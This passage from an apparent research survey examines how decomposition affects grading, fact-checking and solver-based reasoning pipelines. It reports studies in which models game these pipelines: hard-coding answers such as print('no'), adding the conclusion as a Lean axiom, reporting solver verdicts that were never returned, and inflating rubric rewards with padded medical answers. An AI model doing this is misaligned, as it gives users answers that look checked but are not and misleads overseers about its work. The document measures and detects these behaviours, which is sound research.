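| D | Poor spelling | 8 | 8 |
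| E | Relies on one unsourced statistic | 4 | 4 |
| F | Clumsy writing and poor spelling | 6 | 6 |

The pipeline ranks A and B below C and D, although the teacher prefers A and B. Lowering both 3-point deductions to 1 point corrects that ranking, but E then scores 8 and moves above F.

No other deductions work either. Let u, r, c and s be the deductions for an unsourced statistic, relying on one statistic, clumsy writing and poor spelling. Ranking A above C requires u < c, and ranking B above D requires r < s. Adding these gives

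u + r < c + s

so E always finishes ahead of F, the reverse of the teacher's ranking.

Someone who notices the problem can add a criterion for the combination. But ten yes/no criteria form 45 pairs, and a grader who sees one criterion at a time can't tell which pairs matter.

Real evaluators also depart from fixed weights. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) predicted guests' overall hotel ratings on Tripadvisor from their ratings of aspects such as rooms and location. A method that assumed only that a higher aspect rating never lowers the overall rating had up to 69% less avoidable error than a weighted sum. However, this gain was modest compared with the random variation in the ratings, so a weighted sum may be good enough for many purposes. They also cite interviews about who should get priority for a kidney transplant, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds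 or other rules that a weighted sum can't capture.

### Human judges who each saw one step

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested separate scoring with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against it.

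Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The argument failed if any step failed. For comparison, judges also rated claims with no evidence and claims supported directly by quotes.

| Evidence for the claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
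| Quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would score 51%. The judges therefore caught nearly all the false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, aiming to accept few false claims. Under a different setting, accuracy with subclaims was only 55%. With so few arguments, the 4-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

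The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers, but a reader of the whole review would learn that one of them was a college graduate. In such cases, according to Ought, the claim looks more than 60% likely given the quote but less than 10% likely given the full text. The details that undermined the claim were scattered through the review, and a rebuttal could contain only about 200 characters of quotes.

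Judges could also reject true claims for a similar reason. One review described a character named Ruth suffering a series of small cruelties, including a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her book. The whole paragraph made the film sound good, but no single sentence did. Ought found that ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 cases in which judges rejected a true claim.

The experiment can't measure an accuracy gap, because no judge saw the whole argument at once. The claims may also have been unusually easy to split, since Ought's staff wrote them and were told to choose claims that suited the format.

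### Splitting claims in fact-checking

Fact-checking allows a more direct comparison because a program can check a claim whole or in parts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested both in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. In their pipeline, GPT-4o mini splits a text into subclaims, a search finds evidence for each, and a verifier scores how well the evidence supports each subclaim. The program combines the scores and labels the text "supported" if the result is above 0.5.

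The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on supported texts and accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. VeriScore, Wice and FactScore are three ways of splitting text into subclaims, and FactScore produces the most.

| Text | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
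| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On Wikipedia claims, splitting lowered the accuracy of the stronger verifier, MiniCheck, by 3 to 9 points. The gains elsewhere were only about 2 points. With 382 Wikipedia claims and 184 responses, gains that small could easily be chance, but the 9-point loss is much less likely to be.

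Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. If A(whole) and A(part) are the verifier's accuracy on the full text and on a simpler part, splitting helps when

A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here e is the error rate from searching once for the whole text, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for every part. Suppose E is 10% and e is negligible. A weak verifier that improves from 55% on whole texts to 65% on parts ends up at 58.5%, so splitting helps, but a strong verifier that improves from 80% to 84% drops to 75.6%, so splitting hurts. The researchers didn't measure E and e separately, so the formula is a plausible explanation that they haven't fully tested.

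A further experiment fits it, though. The researchers varied the text length and the number of subclaims, and measured F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 with no splitting to 0.73 with six subclaims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Some of the added errors come from losing the connections between parts. Hu and colleagues list the loss of causal, comparative and contrastive relationships as a common fault. In one passage, the success of a Russian fighter jet was said to depend on several factors. FactScore turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", leaving out what the factor affects.

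Better splitting can recover much of the lost performance. When GPT-4o checked the subclaims for such faults and rewrote them, FactScore's result on ChatGPT responses, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier, rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for checking the responses whole.

The rule for combining scores also affects the verdict. Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight but still lets high scores offset them. Suppose one subclaim is false and scores 0.2, while every true one scores 0.9. The combined score is 0.42 ("unsupported") with two true subclaims and 0.65 ("supported") with eight. Splitting the true parts more finely can therefore hide the same false detail.

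Other studies also found that splitting helps only under certain conditions. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised verifiers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers don't necessarily do best with the smallest possible subclaims, and introduced a small model trained to choose how far to split. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each subclaim came with evidence selected for it. Repeating the same evidence for every subclaim sometimes lowered accuracy.

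Bad splits may now be less of a problem. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 text segments. Eleven had bad splits, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

### Grading by criterion or overall

Language models now grade essays and other models' answers, often using a list of criteria called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to get a single score from a rubric. In explicit aggregation, a model checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted results. In implicit aggregation, the model sees all the criteria and gives one overall score.

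*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models without extra training. It measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large disagreements count more. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on overall grades. On separate traits such as grammar and organisation, its best results were 0.41 on one set of essays and 0.32 on another. The essays may explain much of this gap, because the overall grades came from a third set with a different scale. A model could also misjudge individual traits and still produce a good total if its errors cancel out.

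Checking criteria in isolation may do little harm by itself. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same models the same criteria either one at a time or as a whole rubric. They were testing whether cheaper models that output only probabilities could replace these graders, and they reached the same conclusions either way, so the evidence about isolation is only indirect. The experiment also doesn't test how to combine verdicts, because in both versions the models judged each criterion and never gave an overall grade.

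Studies disagree about how much the combining step matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives cases where equal weights rank a worse answer first, for example when several minor style points outweigh a factual error. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only the weights and grouping, keeping the verdict on each criterion fixed, and found no consistent improvement. This is good evidence against putting much effort into the weights, but weaker evidence that interactions between criteria don't matter, because every method in the comparison used the same separate scores and none asked a model to judge the whole answer.

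*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a sum with an overall score, using the same criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B to answer medical questions, rewarding it with a weighted sum of criteria. Its score on a rubric-based medical test rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria from physicians, about whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

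The researchers could see the incentive before training. When they edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning one more item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them recovered a third. Adding up separate scores therefore explains a substantial part of the loss, but most of it remained. Training also pushes a model towards whatever earns points most easily, so a weighted sum is probably less harmful for grading answers that haven't been optimised to score well on it.

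Separate scores may not reflect separate judgments. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examined 25 base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Shifting a model's internal activity along the direction linked to one essay criterion changed the score for that criterion, but shifting it along another criterion's direction often changed that score about as much. Human graders have a related weakness, the halo effect, in which their overall impression of an essay influences their score for each trait.

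Accurate scores for the parts can still help. *ICLE++* (2026) added trait scores to systems that predict an essay's overall grade. When a model predicted the trait scores, the results were mixed for essays on familiar topics and slightly better for essays on new ones. The predictions were much better when the trait scores came from human graders.

### Two tasks where decomposition helped

In *TOKEN*, AlKhamissi, Ladhak and colleagues (2022) improved hate-speech detection, a task that seems to call for judgment, by splitting it into parts. They trained BART, a small language model, to state whether a post was offensive, whether it targeted a group or an individual, and which group it targeted. The model then decided whether the post was hate speech. With 16 training examples, this method had an F1 of 58.9, against 45.3 for a version that gave only the final label. With 128 examples, it scored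 70.3 against 60.1. With 1,024, the label-only version was slightly ahead, at 74.0 against 72.8.

The dataset had no hate-speech labels, so the researchers derived them from its other labels, counting a post as hate speech if it was offensive and targeted a group. A model that got both parts right would always get the answer right, and with few examples, the subtasks effectively taught it the definition. The model also wrote everything in one pass with the post still in its context, so the design resembles chain-of-thought decomposition more than factored decomposition.

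AlKhamissi and colleagues also added a subtask without a simple label, in which the model had to describe the stereotype a post implied. This lowered F1 at every training size, for example from 64.5 to 60.0 with 32 examples.

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) improved question answering about scientific papers by having a person inspect each step of a pipeline and fix the ones that failed. They used a GPT-3 model from 2022 for all their questions.

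| Question | Number tested | Original pipeline | Improved pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The original pipeline was already constrained, since it picked a single paragraph from the paper and answered from that. On the question about following the treatment, it wrongly reported 51 times that the paper didn't mention the subject, each time after picking a paragraph without the answer. Choosing several paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding example answers raised it to 70%. These gains came from finding the right text and providing examples, so they don't show that separate steps beat free-form reasoning over the same text.

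Reppert and colleagues tried putting the paper itself into the prompt. This scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what it was, well below the improved pipeline. But GPT-3 models of that period handled long texts poorly, so a current model might do much better. A simple keyword search scored 94% on the first question, which suggests answering that question required very little weighing of evidence.

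In both studies, a person could check most of the parts without knowing the final answer, and a fairly simple rule connected the parts to that answer. A post is hate speech if two conditions hold, and a trial used a placebo if the paper describes one. Most essay grades have no such rule. But a simple rule isn't enough. A claim is supported if all its parts are, yet splitting claims still hurt the stronger fact-checker, partly because some parts no longer made sense alone.

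### When accuracy means agreement

These tasks also differ in what counts as a correct answer. Whether a trial used a placebo is a fact about the trial. Ought's experiment compared answers with the opinion of an expert who had read the whole review, although the experts chose claims they considered clear. An essay has no correct grade beyond what graders give it, so "accuracy" in essay scoring means agreement with human graders.

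That agreement can be low even between people. On one set of essays by English learners, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a rater's score exactly matched the rounded average of the other raters' scores only 51% of the time. Graders who agree on the score for each criterion can still disagree on the overall score. Using a simplified model of peer review at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if all reviewers combined their criterion scores the same way.

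The way researchers build the reference score can also favour one method. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), the reference total is the sum of human scores on separate criteria, because the raters never gave an overall grade. A pipeline that adds up criterion scores has an advantage there because it uses the same rule, and the total omits any interaction between criteria that the raters might have noticed. The paper recommends that future work have both models and people assign overall grades directly. Comparing those grades with summed scores, on the same essays and with the same model, would measure the accuracy gap for grading.

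Language model judges can disagree about which answers are better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from before and after training, without a rubric. For medical questions, both usually chose the answers from before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. For science questions, DeepSeek chose the earlier answers in 1% of pairs and Luna in 90%.

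## Pipelines in which the model solves the problem before it formalizes it

A pipeline's accuracy doesn't show whether its answers came from its fixed steps. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it replies. It may work out the answer there and then write a program that only prints it. It may also write a proper program but report a result that the solver never returned. In both cases free-form reasoning produced the answer, so the pipeline can match the accuracy of free-form reasoning.

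### Two ways around the solver

Suppose the question is: "Mia reaches the airport five minutes before her flight leaves. Will she catch it?" Most people would say no, because they know that boarding closes earlier than that. The question doesn't mention boarding, so a strict translation contains very little:

```
MinutesBeforeDeparture(mia, 5)

Question: Catches(mia, flight)
```

The solver can't prove that Mia catches the flight or that she misses it, so it returns "unknown". But if the model has already decided on "no" in its trace, it could write this Python program instead:

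```
print("no")
```

The program runs and gives the expected answer, but it computes nothing. The model could instead keep the strict translation, ignore the "unknown", and tell the user that the solver returned "no". A test that checks only the final answer would accept both responses.

The model could also add "Mia does not catch the flight" as an axiom, a statement the solver accepts without proof. The solver would then return "no", but only because the model had given it the conclusion. A rule about when boarding closes would be a real premise, which a reader could check separately.

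### Solving in the trace

Models are often better at solving a problem directly than at formalizing it. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six models both ways on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles. Formalizing was less accurate in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, even though the model could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan. Most of the remaining semantic errors came from constraints the model wrote incorrectly, for example by treating a start time as an end time.

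The researchers also read 160 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces were mainly about the code. In the rest, it tried to solve the problem itself, and sometimes it copied its solution into the program.

A follow-up study, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), measured this on 2,000 traces and their programs. The traces came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B working on calendar scheduling, meeting planning, logic grid puzzles and BlocksWorld, a planning task about rearranging blocks.

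A passage counts as solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns. In the paper's toy example, Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The model is formalizing when it writes that Ann's chair number must be lower than Bob's, and solving when it works out that Ann must be in chair 1 because neither Bob nor Cy can be.

A separate language model labelled every paragraph, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 103 of 110. It found solver-like passages in 85% of the traces, and these passages made up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, they contained a complete answer.

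The researchers then compared each program with its trace to see how much of the answer in the program came from the trace. The last column of the table covers only cases where the trace's answer was wrong.

| Type of program | What it does | Number | Correct despite a wrong answer in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Prints the trace's answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Computes an answer, but with some decisions copied from the trace | 88 | 1 of 13 |
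| Steered | Searches in an order, or with a tie-break, chosen to return the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

About 9% of the programs that ran had therefore taken something from the trace's answer. When that answer was correct, all four types of program were correct at least 93% of the time, so checking the output can't distinguish a hard-coded program from one that computes its answer. When the trace's answer was wrong, only a program that did its own search had much chance of correcting it. But 37 of the 84 independent programs still printed the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before writing either the trace or the program.

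Solving in the trace had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. Among traces for the same problem, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of solver-like text was associated with a 0.7-point increase in the program's probability of being correct (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). Most of the solving was redundant because the program usually repeated it.

To keep the model from solving scheduling problems before formalizing them, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1". The program received the real values only when it ran, so the model had almost no information to solve the problems with. Solver-like text fell by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but that gain could be due to chance. Warning the model not to solve the problem removed only about a quarter of the solver-like text.

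Placeholders improved accuracy most where copying had been most common. GPT-OSS had hard-coded 40 of the 100 Python programs it wrote for meeting planning. With placeholders, its accuracy on this task rose from 66% to 82%, partly because it correctly solved problems on which it had previously copied from its trace.

### Adding the conclusion as an axiom

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for translations that make a proof possible when a faithful translation would not. They gave 303 problems from the logic datasets FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote axioms and proofs in Lean, a language with a checker that accepts a proof only if its conclusion follows from the axioms. The checker cannot verify that the axioms match the original text.

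When models wrote the axioms and the proof in one pass, the researchers found no systematic gaming. In some runs, they told the models which answer to prove, whether or not it was correct, and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Of 124 wrong answers the researchers classified, 95 came from faithful translations.

Splitting the work into two stages changed the results. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement to be proved, then had to prove the statement in a separate call without changing the axioms. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself in 59, world knowledge in 17, and something with no basis in the text or in common sense in 13. In another 12, it introduced a contradiction, from which anything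 can be proved.

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a fallback. On problems where it added one in only some runs, it averaged 2.06 attempts in those runs and 1.31 in the others. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage.

One FOLIO problem shows both behaviours. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that connects winning in a host city with winning at the Games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the axiom was not legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion, and answered "true".

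The expected answer was "true", so only DeepSeek-R1 was marked correct. It had written in its trace that this reading would make the proof trivial. The language model that Kim and colleagues used to detect unfaithful translations did not flag the problem.

Even so, splitting the work lowered accuracy overall. Among GPT-5's FOLIO outputs that compiled, 85.3% were correct with one pass and 69.9% with two stages. Over three runs, GPT-5 gave a definite answer when the correct answer was "uncertain" 90 times with two stages and 13 times with one pass. Added axioms can't explain all of these errors, since GPT-5 added axioms in only 73 of its FOLIO attempts. The only worked example in the second-stage prompt was a successful proof, which may have encouraged GPT-5 to produce a proof.

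On FOLIO, a model loses points for answering "true" or "false" when the correct answer is "uncertain". StrategyQA has only "yes" and "no" answers, so replacing "unknown" with a best guess can only raise a model's score.

### Reporting a verdict that the solver did not return

Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and the misreported verdicts in the contract study are an example. The models also invented premises, so even a verdict that the solver did return could depend on one of them.

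The table compares the accuracy of the verdicts the models reported with the accuracy of the verdicts obtained by running the solver. The last column excludes invalid programs.

| Model | Reported by the model | From the solver | From the solver, valid programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 64.2% |
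| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 59.0% |

The reported verdicts were more accurate than the solver's for all five models, by 5 to 21 points. Invalid programs account for much of this difference, and for nearly all of it with GPT-OSS and Llama. Another reason to doubt the difference for Claude is that the paper's breakdown of Claude's errors with the solver adds up to only 12% of cases. That would put the solver's accuracy at 88%, above the 83% for Claude's reported verdicts.

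Where the reported verdicts really were better, the model was probably compensating for gaps in its own translation. In 21.5% of all cases, the solver returned "neutral" from DeepSeek's formulas when the correct label was "entailed", even under the strict labels. A model can correct such an error by drawing on the contract itself, but its formulas then don't support the verdict it gives. Some of the mismatches may also come from the model wrongly predicting what the solver would return.

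Models seem to have little trouble repeating a solver's verdict when they receive one. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five small open models a solver's verdicts on randomly generated logic formulas. With neutral prompts, four models always repeated the verdict correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. But misleading text in or beside the formula often changed the answer.

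Random formulas are an easy case because a model has no prior bias toward any answer. It might be less likely to repeat the solver's "unknown" when asked whether Mia will catch her flight. Huang and Deng recommend bypassing the model at this point and showing the user the answer computed from the solver's verdict.

### How filling in the verdict affects the accuracy gap

Suppose the solver settles a share s of the questions with accuracy a, and the model answers the rest with accuracy m. Then

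accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × m

For example, suppose that the solver settles 40% of a set of yes/no commonsense questions and gets 90% of those right, while free-form reasoning would score 80% on any part of the set. If the pipeline guesses at random whenever the solver returns "unknown", it scores

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%

and the accuracy gap is 14 points. If the model fills in the missing verdicts, the pipeline scores

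0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84%

and the gap becomes −4. The pipeline now appears to beat free-form reasoning, although free-form reasoning produced 60% of its answers. The constraint applies only to the other 40%.

Having the model solve the problem before formalizing it can be sensible if users know which answers came from the solver. Cotnareanu and colleagues state that ARGOS, their system that searches for missing premises, falls back on the model's votes when the solver can't decide. For other pipelines, researchers could report the share of questions the solver settled, and the accuracy on those questions and on the rest.

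### Reasoning that a translation needs

Some of the reasoning a model does before translation is needed to write the constraints, and isn't a way around the solver. In one of the calendar problems, Frank doesn't want to meet after 9:30. Before writing the constraint, the model has to decide whether this means the meeting must start by 9:30 or end by then. Amonkar and colleagues count this decision as interpretation. The model then went through everyone's calendar and found that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only possible slot, which they count as solving. Its program searched all the slots anyway and found the same one.

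Working through a problem may also help a model write code that runs. When the trace contained no solving, 25% of programs crashed, compared with 12% when it contained some. But the difference might have another cause, since replacing nearly all the solving with placeholders didn't lower accuracy.

Interpretation is much harder to separate from solving on commonsense questions. A scheduling problem gives the times, and the program still has to search through them. But to formalize the question about Mia, the model has to realise that boarding times matter and recall roughly when boarding closes. By then it has practically answered the question, even if it then writes a program that really computes the answer.

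One check would be to change a fact and rerun the program. If Mia arrives three hours early, a program that compares her arrival with the boarding time will change its answer, but a program that only runs `print("no")` won't. The check can't show whether the model chose the rule before or after deciding on the answer.

### Evidence from commonsense tasks

Researchers have measured solving in the trace in detail on scheduling problems and puzzles, added axioms on logic problems, and misreported verdicts mainly on contracts. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to commonsense questions. It uses 30 benchmarks, including all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, some of which test commonsense understanding. In one of its baselines, the model writes a Python program for each question.

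With Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than half of these programs hard-coded the answer, even on tasks that suit programming. One question was how many large objects in a picture were in front of one object and behind another. The program set two counts to zero, described the picture in comments, changed the counts to 2 and 1, and returned 3, but the correct answer was 1.

The model nearly always wrote trivial programs for problems that don't suit programming, such as understanding emotions. Stein and colleagues consider these programs equivalent to chain-of-thought with an unnecessary call to Python. Writing programs lowered accuracy only slightly on such tasks, but this is weak evidence that formal translation works on them, because the model had hardly translated anything.

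Their system rejects hard-coded answers and asks for a new program. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks that suit programming, this raised accuracy by 5.2 points on the 1,138 questions where it replaced a hard-coded answer. On problems that don't suit programming, requiring a real program could lower accuracy, as one would expect if the hard-coded answers had been hiding a loss.

No published study seems to have tested whether models solve StrategyQA questions before formalizing them. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* reports that a solver pipeline scored 54.5% on StrategyQA, while chain-of-thought scored 60.6%. The Llama 2 model in that pipeline wrote premises without stating an answer, but it could still have chosen them to fit an answer it had already reached. The placeholder method would be difficult to use here, because it would hide words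 such as "Aristotle" and "laptop", which the model needs to recall the relevant dates.
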